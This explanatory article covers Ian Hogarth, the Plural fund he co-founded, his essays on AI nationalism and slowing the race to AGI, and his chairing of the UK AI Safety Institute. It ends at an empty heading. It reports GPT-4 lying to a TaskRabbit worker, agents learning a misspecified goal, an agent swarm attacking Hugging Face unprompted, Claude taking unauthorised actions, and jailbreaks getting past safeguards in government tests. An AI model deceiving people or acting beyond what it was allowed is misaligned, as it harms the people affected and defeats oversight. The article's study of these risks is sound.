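# Plural, the European venture fund co-founded by Ian Hogarth, and its partners' views on AI

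## Plural's founders and Hogarth's writing on AI before 2023

Plural is a European venture capital firm that invests outside investors' money in young technology companies. Ian Hogarth, Taavet Hinrikus, Sten Tamkivi and Khaled Helioui founded it in 2021 and launched it publicly in June 2022. In November 2026 it raised €1 billion for European companies in fields including defence, energy and AI (Dina, 2026, *Plural raises €1bn for Europe’s defence, energy and AI founders*).

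Hogarth's views on AI matter more to government than most venture investors' do. In April 2023 he published an essay urging a slower race to advanced AI, and two months later the British government made him chair of its new body for testing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). By then he had personal stakes in dozens of AI companies and had been publishing arguments about AI for five years. At least at first, he wrote mostly about states competing for power and rather little about machines escaping control.

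### Four founders and a €250 million fund

Hogarth studied engineering at Cambridge, where his master's project was a computer vision system for classifying breast cancer biopsy images, according to the author note in Hogarth and Benaich's *State of AI Report* (2021). He co-founded the concert service Songkick in 2007 and sold it to Warner Music ten years later, as Matthews (2022) noted in *Plural holds EUR 250m final close for debut early-stage fund*. UKTN's *Meet Plural, the £216m investment fund launched by founders, for founders* reports that Hinrikus was Skype's first employee and later co-founded the money-transfer company Wise, whose chair he left in December 2021. Tamkivi, also Estonian, was a Skype executive before co-founding the start-up Teleport. Helioui ran the games company Bigpoint from 2013 to 2017 and was an early backer of Uber and Deliveroo, according to Estonian World's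 *Estonian entrepreneurs co-found a €250 million European investment fund*.

Those careers are the fund's selling point. Plural only takes partners who are former founders or "operators", the industry's word for people who have helped run a company rather than finance one, and it calls them peers. When a fifth partner joined, Hogarth described the premise as "scar tissue" in *mRNA pioneer and founder turned investor Carina Namih joins Plural*. He wrote that people who have been through the misery of building a company can help others through it, and that a "spreadsheet crunching VC" can't.

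The first fund closed at €250 million, against a target of €150 million. Plural planned to lead funding rounds of €1 million to €10 million. In a funding round, a company sells new shares, and the lead investor negotiates the terms and usually invests the most. Each partner would do only four or five deals a year, Silicon Republic reported, and the team had already made 14 investments by launch day. At that pace, a partner can plausibly spend substantial time with each new company, although the total number of companies grows each year.

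Plural also claimed that just 8% of European venture investors were former operators, compared with more than half in the United States, according to the launch statement in FF News' *Founders launch Plural, a €250m fund for fellow ‘Unemployables’*. The statement gave no source for either number. Some press coverage changed "operators" to "entrepreneurs", a narrower group. Even if the gap is as large as Plural claimed, it doesn't follow that former operators pick better companies. Plural was betting that they do, and in 2022 it had no returns to test this.

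AI does not come up in that launch statement. The early investments highlighted in the press were in energy storage, virtual worlds and digital collectibles. Plural's connection to the AI debate came through Hogarth, who was involved in it before the firm existed.

Hogarth's connection to AI was partly financial. As an angel investor, he had put his own money into more than 150 very young companies by 2023, over 50 of them in AI. In *State of AI Report*, Hogarth and Benaich (2022) declared his stakes in Anthropic, a developer of frontier models started by former OpenAI researchers, and Helsing, a German company making AI for defence.

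### "AI Nationalism"

Hogarth gave a talk on AI and geopolitics for nine months before posting it on his website in June 2018 as *AI Nationalism*. *AI Nationalism* predicted that progress in machine learning (software that learns a task from data instead of following written rules) would push governments into an arms race. Hogarth used "arms race" mostly as a figure of speech for a contest in which what each side has is worth more the further it is ahead of the other.

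Hogarth gave three reasons why states would compete over AI in particular. Machine learning would create huge businesses and destroy millions of jobs, so the country that invested best might end up the richest. It would also change warfare, through cyberattack and autonomous weapons. Finally, more general AI would eventually speed up science itself, which he thought might be the most destabilising of the three, since one country could, for example, get a working fusion reactor years before any other. Governments had become involved in oil and nuclear technology for similar reasons, and had stayed involved.

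The gains would also fall very unevenly. Seven American and Chinese companies dominated commercial AI, and they paid little tax outside their home markets. Hogarth quoted Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, who expected that most other countries would be unable to tax AI profits to support their displaced workers and would have to become economically dependent on whichever power supplied their software. Hogarth called this "tantamount to a new kind of colonialism". The investor Matt Clifford, whom Hogarth had thanked for comments on the draft, picked out the same idea in *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, where he wrote of "AI client states". By the following spring, the label had appeared in a New Statesman (2019) article on rivalry between the great powers.

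Hogarth listed nine ways governments would act, roughly from the most common to the rarest: research grants, technical standards, subsidies for venture capital, direct stakes in companies, state purchasing, blocking foreign takeovers, blocking foreign investment, blocking foreign partnerships, and nationalisation. He expected much more activity at the rarer end of the list over the following few years.

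Hogarth used Britain as his test case because it had DeepMind, which he called arguably the most important AI lab in the world, and had let Google buy it in 2014 for £400 million. He reckoned that staying independent would have cost DeepMind close to half a billion dollars, which a company without revenue could hardly have raised in 2014. But he found it hard to believe that the sale had left Britain better off, and he asked whether the government should have blocked it or could still buy the lab back. By his account, neither main party wanted to think about it. Conservative MPs kept bringing up British Leyland, the state-owned carmaker that failed, while Labour was more interested in railways. He recommended a much larger national strategy in which the state would invest in British AI companies and protect them from foreign buyers. Britain was then planning to spend around £500 million on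 AI over several years, and he asked what would happen if it spent something closer to its annual defence budget of £45 billion.

Hogarth knew there was a tension in this. He thought nationalism was dangerous, and that a race between states could shorten the time to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do the intellectual work that people can do. He ultimately wanted AI to become a global public good under a non-profit body, "some kind of cross between Wikipedia, and The UN". He justified telling Britain to join in by borrowing George Orwell's distinction between patriotism, which is defensive, and nationalism, which is the pursuit of power over others. He argued that stronger small countries would make the eventual public good more likely.

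He gave little argument for that last step. A protected British champion still adds a competitor to the AI race, and a rival government can't easily tell defensive AI spending from offensive. But a country with no AI industry has nothing to bargain with. Eight years later, Benaich (2026) made much the same case for Europe in *State of AI Report 2026*, arguing that it should have enough capability of its own to keep essential work running through a cutoff and to negotiate.

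### The essay against 2025 and 2026

Hogarth was most accurate about governments controlling access to AI. In 2018 he identified semiconductors as the weakest link in China's strategy and expected more trouble around Taiwan and Korea. By late 2022 Washington had ordered the chip designers NVIDIA and AMD to stop selling China their best AI chips. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) found that, in addition to the chip controls, governments were shutting foreign firms out of incentives for high-speed computing and requiring local content in the AI supply chain. In June 2026 a US directive barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everybody to comply, and announced on July 1 that access was back. None of the nine actions on Hogarth's list quite covers this, because he had pictured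 governments stopping foreigners from buying AI companies, not from using their products. But the directive did expose the dependence he had described.

Hogarth's reasoning about the cost of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, has aged badly. He observed that the leading companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, a small sum for a government, so in theory Britain, Canada, Germany or Singapore could compete directly with the United States and China. In 2026 four American companies planned about $733 billion of capital spending between them, according to Benaich. That is more than ten times the defence budget Hogarth had used as a deliberately extravagant comparison. Pledges for the national AI programmes that Benaich tallied came to about $138 billion, and some of those were still in procurement.

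Hogarth wrote that investment in AI could grow 10 to 100 times over if governments recognised its importance. The biggest technology companies had spent perhaps $20–30 billion on AI in 2016, and $733 billion is roughly 25 to 35 times as much, though the two figures don't measure the same thing. But most of the growth came from companies. This weakens his advice to Britain more than his forecast, because the advice relied on the idea that a medium-sized country could become a leader in AI through government spending.

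Hogarth wrongly predicted that the US would take no antitrust action against Google or Amazon, since Washington would want them strong against China. The US Justice Department sued Google in 2020, the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023, and in August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

Google still owns DeepMind. In 2018, Hogarth praised OpenAI as a non-profit step towards AI as a public good. OpenAI and Anthropic now have combined annualised revenue of about $105 billion.

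### The State of AI Report

On 29 June 2018, sixteen days after the essay, Hogarth and Nathan Benaich published the first State of AI Report. Benaich runs Air Street Capital, a venture firm that invests in AI companies. The report is a free annual slide deck (188 slides in 2021) with sections on research, industry and politics. Hogarth and Benaich relied mostly on their own judgment, describing each edition as a compilation of the most interesting things they had seen. They sent drafts to outside reviewers and occasionally did their own counts.

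Each edition ends with six to ten predictions for the following twelve months, which the authors grade in the next edition. Grading their own predictions is an obvious weakness, but they publish a reason with each verdict, so readers can dispute it. Of the 39 graded predictions from the five editions that Hogarth co-wrote, 21 were hits, 4 were partial hits and 14 were misses, with the worst results in the first year, according to the running tally in the State of AI Report (2026).

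Several of those first-year predictions came directly from "AI Nationalism". The full list, in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), includes a 2018 forecast that chip access would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war, and another that a rich country's government would block an American or Chinese takeover of a leading machine learning company. Neither had come true after a year. A third, that a major research institution would stop publishing key work because of geopolitical worries, counts as correct, partly because OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2. That seems generous, since OpenAI said it was worried about misuse rather than rival states.

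In 2022 Hogarth and Benaich reassessed some old predictions under the heading "better late than never" and marked both of those misses "Yes". That was fair for the chip prediction but more doubtful for the takeover one. They wrote that Britain, among others, had blocked NVIDIA's purchase of the chip designer Arm, but elsewhere on the same slide they described the deal as "formally cancelled". The current scorecard still lists both predictions as misses, which is right because they had a one-year deadline. Two more of the late passes were based on Anthropic's legal form and on a $100 million funding round at Helsing. Hogarth owned shares in both companies, which the deck disclosed about a hundred slides later.

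Safety took up more space in later editions. The 2021 edition covered it in a series of slides in the politics section, mostly about alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Hogarth and Benaich counted fewer than 100 people doing this work at seven leading organisations. Their summary slide gives fewer than 50 at "the major AI labs", perhaps because it leaves out the universities included in the larger count. In the launch post, Benaich and Hogarth (2021) wrote that safety research lagged behind the commercial, civil and military use of AI. According to the 2021 edition, DeepMind had also tried to negotiate a more independent legal structure, and Google had reportedly refused. The structure DeepMind sought was close to what Hogarth wanted for it in 2018.

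According to its archive page, *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) was the first edition to give safety its own section. Hogarth and Benaich now defined AI safety as the study and reduction of *catastrophic* risks from future AI, and AGI as machines that could match and then exceed people at every economically valuable task. They opened with warnings from Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, then turned to experiments. In one, researchers trained agents on a video game in which a coin always sat at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is a small example of the alignment problem, because the agents had learned to play the level well without learning the intended goal.

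*Welcome to State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) counted about 300 people working full-time on AI safety, compared with under 100 in the previous year's report. Some of that increase is probably real, but the 2021 figure covered only alignment researchers at seven organisations. Benaich and Hogarth also found that funding for AI safety trailed far behind funding for making AI more capable, even though they counted all of Anthropic's fundraising as safety money. That classification was flattering to Anthropic, which was itself building large models and in which Hogarth held shares, but their conclusion stands because the classification raised the safety total.

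Two of the nine predictions for the year ahead concerned safety policy and funding. One was that investors would put more than $100 million into dedicated alignment organisations. This counts as correct only because Anthropic raised up to $4 billion. The other was that an elected politician in Britain, the United States or the European Union would back a proposal to regulate AGI labs the way governments regulate laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. None did so within the year.

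That edition, dated 11 October 2022, was Hogarth's last. In *Welcome to State of AI Report 2023*, Benaich (2023) explained that the government had seconded Hogarth to chair its AI taskforce and that he had "stepped back from writing this year". The report's reference page (Benaich, *State of AI Report*) lists Hogarth as co-author from 2018 to 2022 and Benaich as sole author since, with Air Street Capital as publisher. The ninth edition, published in 2026, has the same author and publisher.

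## Hogarth's April 2023 essay on slowing the race to advanced AI

On 13 April 2023, six months after Hogarth's last State of AI Report, the Financial Times published his essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. Rivalry between states was no longer his main worry. The essay begins with a London dinner that February, where he asked an AI researcher how far away AGI was. "It's possible from now onwards," the researcher replied. Hogarth noted that other estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more, but he went home shocked, and then angry that a few private companies were making decisions that might affect everybody on Earth, with no democratic oversight.

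### Why Hogarth thought the race was dangerous

Hogarth thought the abbreviation AGI understated what it described, so he wrote of "God-like AI", which he described as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it. This goes well beyond his earlier definition of AGI as a system that can produce new scientific knowledge and do any task a person can. He connected the two only near the end, where he predicted that someone would eventually remove people from the process of improving AI, after which it could improve itself without limit. He said nobody had built such a system yet.

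His evidence that one might be coming was the growth in compute and training data. By his 2023 figures, the compute used to train the largest model rose from 10^16 operations in 2012 to 10^24 in 2022, a factor of 100 million. Hogarth gave these numbers in FLOPS, or operations per second, which measures a computer's speed. Training compute is a total, so the numbers only make sense as counts of operations. Training data grew much less, by a factor of 300, from 150 gigabytes of labelled images to 45,000 gigabytes. He called the larger amount "the entire internet", although it would fit on a few hard drives.

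Capabilities had grown too. In 2012 the best models recognised images about as well as a beginner. A decade later, according to Hogarth, they could pass the bar exam and write 40 per cent of a software engineer's code. Progress was abrupt. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10 per cent on the bar exam, and its successor GPT-4 scored in the top 10 per cent. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI ran a test in which the model had to get a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a Captcha, the visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. Hogarth took this as a sign that models were learning to deceive people. The test shows that GPT-4 could lie to complete a task, but the testers had set the task, so it isn't evidence that the model had aims of its own.

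Hogarth thought an AGI could be dangerous without malice. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the United Nations asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic, without toxic by-products or harm to fish. The system invents a catalyst that meets every condition but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Alignment research is supposed to prevent such outcomes, but Hogarth thought its progress was "mostly cosmetic". Developers could stop a model from giving harmful answers some of the time, but determined testers kept getting round the safeguards.

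He compared this with the first nuclear test, in 1945. Physicists had worried that the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, but they knew enough to show beforehand that it almost certainly wouldn't. Nobody could do an equivalent calculation for a large language model. This may be the best argument in the essay, since it doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

Hogarth wrote that the core AGI labs employed fewer than 100 alignment researchers. Alignment researchers made up 2 per cent of staff at DeepMind, about 7 per cent at OpenAI and 42 per cent at Anthropic. These were all 2021 figures. He left out the higher, broader count from his 2022 report. Including it would have made the shortage look a little less severe.

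Meanwhile the companies were competing harder. Their founders knew the risks. Shane Legg of DeepMind had called AI the "number one risk for this century" in 2011, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the bad case was "lights out for all of us". Hogarth thought they carried on because they believed success would greatly benefit humanity, because each had persuaded himself that the outcome would be better if his own organisation was in control, and because they wanted a place in history. Funding had also grown. In 2012 DeepMind was the only AGI start-up and received $23 million, while in 2023, by Hogarth's figures, at least eight organisations were raising $20 billion between them. He wrote that many of the people involved, whom he did not name, privately admitted they had no way to slow down together, and he believed they would welcome government intervention.

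### Hearings, chips and "The Island"

Hogarth based his model of regulation on biology. Governments control gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous, much more strictly than new drugs, and have sometimes halted it altogether after laboratory accidents. He wanted similarly strict controls on attempts to build God-like AI, and rules like those for drugs, with trials before approval, for narrowly useful systems. But GPT-4 was neither narrow nor God-like, and Hogarth gave no test for deciding when a developer should move from one set of rules to the other.

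He illustrated the strict regime with a thought experiment called The Island. Experts trying to build God-like AI would work in a highly secure, air-gapped facility, with no network connection to the outside world. Governments would outlaw all other attempts. Developers could sell a system "off-island" only when it was provably safe. Hogarth's precedent for the institution was CERN, the non-profit intergovernmental laboratory in Geneva that runs the world's largest particle physics facility.

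CERN is a good precedent for countries sharing the cost of research and removing the profit motive, but a poor one for confinement, because it publishes its results and no treaty stops anyone else from colliding particles. The Island would need secrecy, a worldwide ban and a way to enforce the ban, which makes it sound more like a weapons laboratory with an inspectorate. Proving safety is an even bigger obstacle. If nobody can predict what a large model will do, as Hogarth had just argued, then nobody can prove it safe, and The Island might never release anything. Perhaps he would have accepted that, but a ban on commercial AGI with no end date is a much larger request than the "slow down" of his title.

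The closest Hogarth came to an enforcement mechanism was having governments regulate who could get new chips. The big labs were waiting for these chips, and he expected models trained in 2024 to use up to 100 times the compute of the largest existing ones. He thought this gave governments until the end of 2023 to take control.

Hogarth also made proposals that needed no new institution. Politicians could hold hearings and ask AI leaders, under oath, when they expected to build God-like AI. They could demand a complete record of the security problems found in testing and evidence that the companies understood their systems and could align them. Independent experts could be invited to cross-examine the witnesses. People working at the labs could press their own bosses on the same points. The companies could coordinate more closely or even merge. OpenAI had already stated in its charter that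 it was willing to "merge and assist", and Hogarth thought the time had come to do so. He had also signed the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4.

Hogarth owned shares in Anthropic, one of the companies he was criticising. He credited it with investing substantially in alignment but saw it as "locked in the same race" as DeepMind and OpenAI. He wrote that he could no longer invest in companies that added to the race, though he would keep backing start-ups that worked on alignment and safety or made narrowly useful AI. He said he would support heavy regulation and a practical plan to turn companies like Anthropic into a CERN-like organisation, but he didn't offer to sell his shares.

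### The case for going faster

Hogarth's younger sister Rosemary, a doctor, learned in 2012 that she had an incurable brain tumour, and she died in 2015 while her family were still hoping for a new treatment. He told this story to show that he understood why people want superhuman AI to arrive soon. He answered only that the risks of continuing without proper governance were too high. He did not estimate how many deaths a delay would cause or how much it would reduce the risk.

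Hogarth could have drawn a better answer from elsewhere in the essay, where he praised AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is the kind of narrow AI that his drug-style regime would allow. If narrow systems can deliver most of the medical benefit, patients lose much less from slowing God-like AI. But if curing brain cancer requires a general scientific intelligence, slowing its development would delay a cure, and Hogarth would be asking people like his sister to bear that delay.

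Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has since taken a similar position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he still argued for slower progress. Grainger (2026) disagreed, arguing in *The worst thing we could do with AI right now?* that the worst thing would be to slow down.

### Objections

The press mostly repeated Hogarth's warning without much argument. The Financial Times columnist John Thornhill gave a more considered response in *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age* (2023). He called the CERN proposal smart but found it hard to imagine anyone creating such an agency quickly.

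Thornhill also reported the complaint that talk of AGI distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, Angelina McMillan-Major and Emily Bender, researchers who had warned for years about large models, wanted attention on the companies' "very real and very present exploitative practices". They were responding to the pause letter, which Hogarth had signed. He discussed present harms, including deepfakes and the suicide of a Belgian man who had been talking to a chatbot, and wrote that governments should tackle both kinds of danger at once. He also quoted Gebru telling developers not to try to build a god, which is close to his own position. But nearly all his detailed proposals were about future systems, and they offered almost nothing to people worried about biased software or badly paid data workers.

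The word "God-like" attracted suspicion as well. Hogarth himself reported that Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute called such fears "hype" that helps companies attract attention and capital. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, similarly describes AGI as a term that companies like OpenAI adopted first as a technical goal and later for marketing. This is a fair criticism of the label, which makes an engineering project sound religious and flatters the people running it, but it is a weaker criticism of the argument, because an alarming claim can sell a product and also be true. Schneier on Security (2023) conceded that the people with this "godlike" vision of AI were serious and meant what they said. A system could also do enormous damage without being godlike. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might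 be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Hogarth knew that American and European researchers feared a Chinese lab might get to AGI first. He replied that the Communist Party was unlikely to let a company build something more powerful than Xi Jinping, and that US chip controls would stop China racing ahead anyway. The first argument was a guess about one government's motives, and a government could also build AGI itself. The second has held up better, though the US lead is small. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from Amodei's November essay in which he writes that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

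A lead of that size allows a short delay but not a long one. Eli Lifland (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave a fuller reply than Hogarth's in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He would have the United States pause AI research to show China it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, the US would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Chinese suspicion is an obvious difficulty. When American companies began urging a slowdown in September 2026, China called it a "Cold War tactic", TechRadar reported in *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026).

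Some readers distrusted Hogarth. The blogger kai1527427 pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence* that the start-up programme Y Combinator had backed Songkick, Hogarth's concert company, and that Altman had later run Y Combinator. That link is weak, since Altman began running Y Combinator seven years after Songkick was founded. Hogarth's Anthropic shares are a better reason for suspicion, because strict rules can protect established companies from newcomers. But he disclosed the shares in the essay, and turning Anthropic into a CERN-like body would presumably have wiped out much of their value. His interest in the start-ups he still meant to fund is harder to dismiss, because an investor moving from general to narrow AI would have benefited from rules that were stricter on general AI, though this doesn't show whether he was right about the risk.

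Amodei raised a different problem in September 2026, when he wrote that slowing down had "made little sense" in 2023. He argued that the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Amodei has an interest in this view because his company was building those models, but it's a serious point against the six-month pause. It has less force against the rest of Hogarth's programme. Legislatures can hold hearings without advanced models, and an international laboratory would take years to negotiate, so 2023 was a sensible time to start.

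### What companies and governments had tried by December 2026

Hogarth predicted that the race would continue until a "major misuse event" woke up the public and governments. In explaining why he changed his mind, Amodei cited AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. The attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, and it was a failure of control rather than the misuse Hogarth had expected.

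By September 2026 both leading American companies were slowing some of their work. Anthropic had paused some training after its model Claude took unauthorised actions, and OpenAI was holding back some training and releases, but neither was stopping, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

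On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic had also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment projects. That is more people than Hogarth's 2023 essay counted working on alignment across all the core labs, but the companies are far bigger now, so alignment may not have a larger share of the staff.

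Six weeks at Anthropic alone is much less than the six months at every lab that Hogarth endorsed in 2023. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Using his model, Lifland estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thought this was a slight underestimate. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expected this to have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks if the practice lasted.

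Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Under StanislavKrym's post, the commenter Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had only finished one round of pretraining and was describing the normal gap before the next as a pause. To address the general problem, Amodei proposes letting independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and Anthropic has begun doing so. This goes further than the hearings Hogarth asked for in one respect, because evaluators inside the company can see things that a witness would leave out.

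Legislators questioned some of the companies' leaders, including Amodei, who testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2023, three months after the essay. But testimony is much less than the complete record of security problems that Hogarth wanted legislators to demand. US government oversight also remained largely voluntary. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei now wants a law that would require testing and let the government block the training or release of a dangerous model. That is close to what Hogarth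 meant by oversight, but it was still a proposal in December 2026.

The companies had cooperated mostly by making statements. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. No leading labs had merged to slow the race. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support, an obstacle Hogarth hadn't mentioned when he urged rivals to combine.

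Nobody had tried The Island or put frontier research under an international body like CERN, and Amodei doesn't want to do either. He thinks stopping or pausing AI is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. His plan leaves private companies in charge of development, with more supervision. Even a looser international agreement was still missing. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) treated global guardrails against losing control of AI as something Britain had yet to secure, and could not secure without the United States and China.

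## Hogarth as chair of the UK's AI Taskforce and institute

On 18 June 2023, two months after the essay, the British government announced that Hogarth would chair its Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are general-purpose AI systems trained on huge amounts of data, such as the language models behind ChatGPT. The Taskforce had £100 million in initial funding, and Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

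The job had changed before Hogarth arrived. When ministers announced the money in April, they mostly wanted to speed up Britain's own work on foundation models. The full title of the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* suggests this by promising to help the country "build and adopt" them. By June, safety research came first because Sunak was about to host an international summit on AI safety. The government also wanted the Taskforce to help develop international guardrails, such as shared safety standards. The new priorities suited Hogarth, given his April essay, but the remit gave him no power to slow anybody down.

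The chair's power was also limited. Hogarth recruited researchers, met the AI companies and wrote public progress reports. A director, Ollie Ilott, who came from the prime minister's private office, led the civil servants. The most senior official in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was accountable for the spending, and ministers answered to Parliament. The government had promised the chair "delegated authority" like that of its Covid vaccine taskforce, but the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said in its first progress report that the usual Treasury controls still applied to its spending. In a written answer to Parliament, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, the minister Ian Murray (2025) said that by Hogarth's last term the post took ten days a year.

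### Recruiting researchers

When Hogarth arrived, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience and had paused his PhD to join. Hogarth measured progress by adding up the team's years of frontier AI experience. The total passed 50 after 11 weeks. It was 150 by 30 October, as he wrote in the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), and 168 by January 2024.

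This measure is slightly odd because it rises with every hire and doesn't show what the team has found out. But in 2023 the government's problem was that it employed almost nobody who could test a frontier model, and Hogarth fixed that quickly. He admitted he couldn't match the companies' pay and had to recruit on "mission" instead. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had led work on AGI governance. Geoffrey Irving, who had run Google DeepMind's team working on the alignment of very capable systems, joined as a research director.

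Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced in October as an expert on social harms, had stepped back by February, and the Cambridge researcher David Krueger returned to academia. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) counted 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May there were more than 30. In June 2026 the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, listed more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding.

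### Getting access to models

Government researchers could do little with frontier models unless the companies gave them access. The companies had promised "early or priority access" by the time Hogarth was appointed, and in September he named Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI among those that had agreed. At the end of October he was still working with the companies to secure that access.

At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, nine companies made a firmer promise to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. Sunak had announced a week earlier that the Taskforce, renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, would become a longer-term AI Safety Institute (AISI). Hogarth stayed on as chair. In February 2024, nearly eight months after the government announced the original promise, he reported that AISI had begun testing models before their release.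 He didn't name the models or say how much of each one the companies had let his researchers see.

AISI planned tests in four areas. "Misuse" covered help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. "Societal impacts" covered effects on the people who use AI. "Autonomous systems" included models' ability to copy themselves, deceive people or build more powerful models. The fourth area was safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from doing harmful things.

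The first results that AISI published in any detail came from an exercise in April 2024. Researchers tested publicly available language models on cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, and safeguards. The safeguards tests used "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, and even basic ones worked, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), which Hogarth also wrote. He had made much the same complaint in his essay, and government researchers had now checked it. Anyone can test a released model, but the companies' cooperation matters for unreleased ones, because a developer can still fix a weakness before release.

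Repeating tests over time proved at least as useful. AISI sorted its cyber tasks into four levels of difficulty, based on the experience a person would typically need. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models in 2023 managed apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience. In 2025 they began to complete some expert-level tasks, which typically need more than ten years. Success on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5 per cent in late 2023 to over 40 per cent. AISI chose the tasks, and a model that completes a few expert tasks isn't yet an expert. But the companies didn't set these tests, and Hogarth had wanted government researchers mainly for independent measurement.

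*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that by the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, run a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants, and found dozens of weaknesses in biological safeguards while working with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Hogarth on voluntary access

Hogarth thought outsiders had to develop the tests, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework". But under a voluntary arrangement, a company still decides whether to share its models for testing. None of his four progress reports discusses what the government should do if a company refused or shared a model too late for useful testing.

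In May 2024, Hogarth wrote that "premature or excessively broad regulation can damage innovation" and that Britain had not yet introduced new legislation. This is very different from The Island, but he was summarising the government's strategy, so the line doesn't show that his own view had changed. Five months after the essay, he had told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that companies and countries were racing to build very powerful systems. Asked whether the technology was overhyped or underhyped, he picked underhyped (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

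He may simply have thought that asking was quicker than legislating, and in 2023 it almost certainly was. A bill would have taken a year or more, and DSIT had nobody to run any tests the bill might have required.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the Labour technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was handling elsewhere. Kyle also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country.

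Hogarth presented the change as a continuation of the institute's work. "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security," he said in a statement quoted in Raywood's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security*. He called the new team and closer ties with the national security community "the next stage".

He was mostly right. The first progress report opened with cyber and biological threats, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on the original advisory board. But Hogarth had also recruited Chowdhury to work on social harms and had made societal impacts one of the four areas for testing, so "from the start" leaves out some later narrowing of focus. Kyle's letter still covered the danger that had worried Hogarth most in 2023, warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. AISI still listed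 alignment and control among its research areas in June 2026.

### The conflict-of-interest agreement

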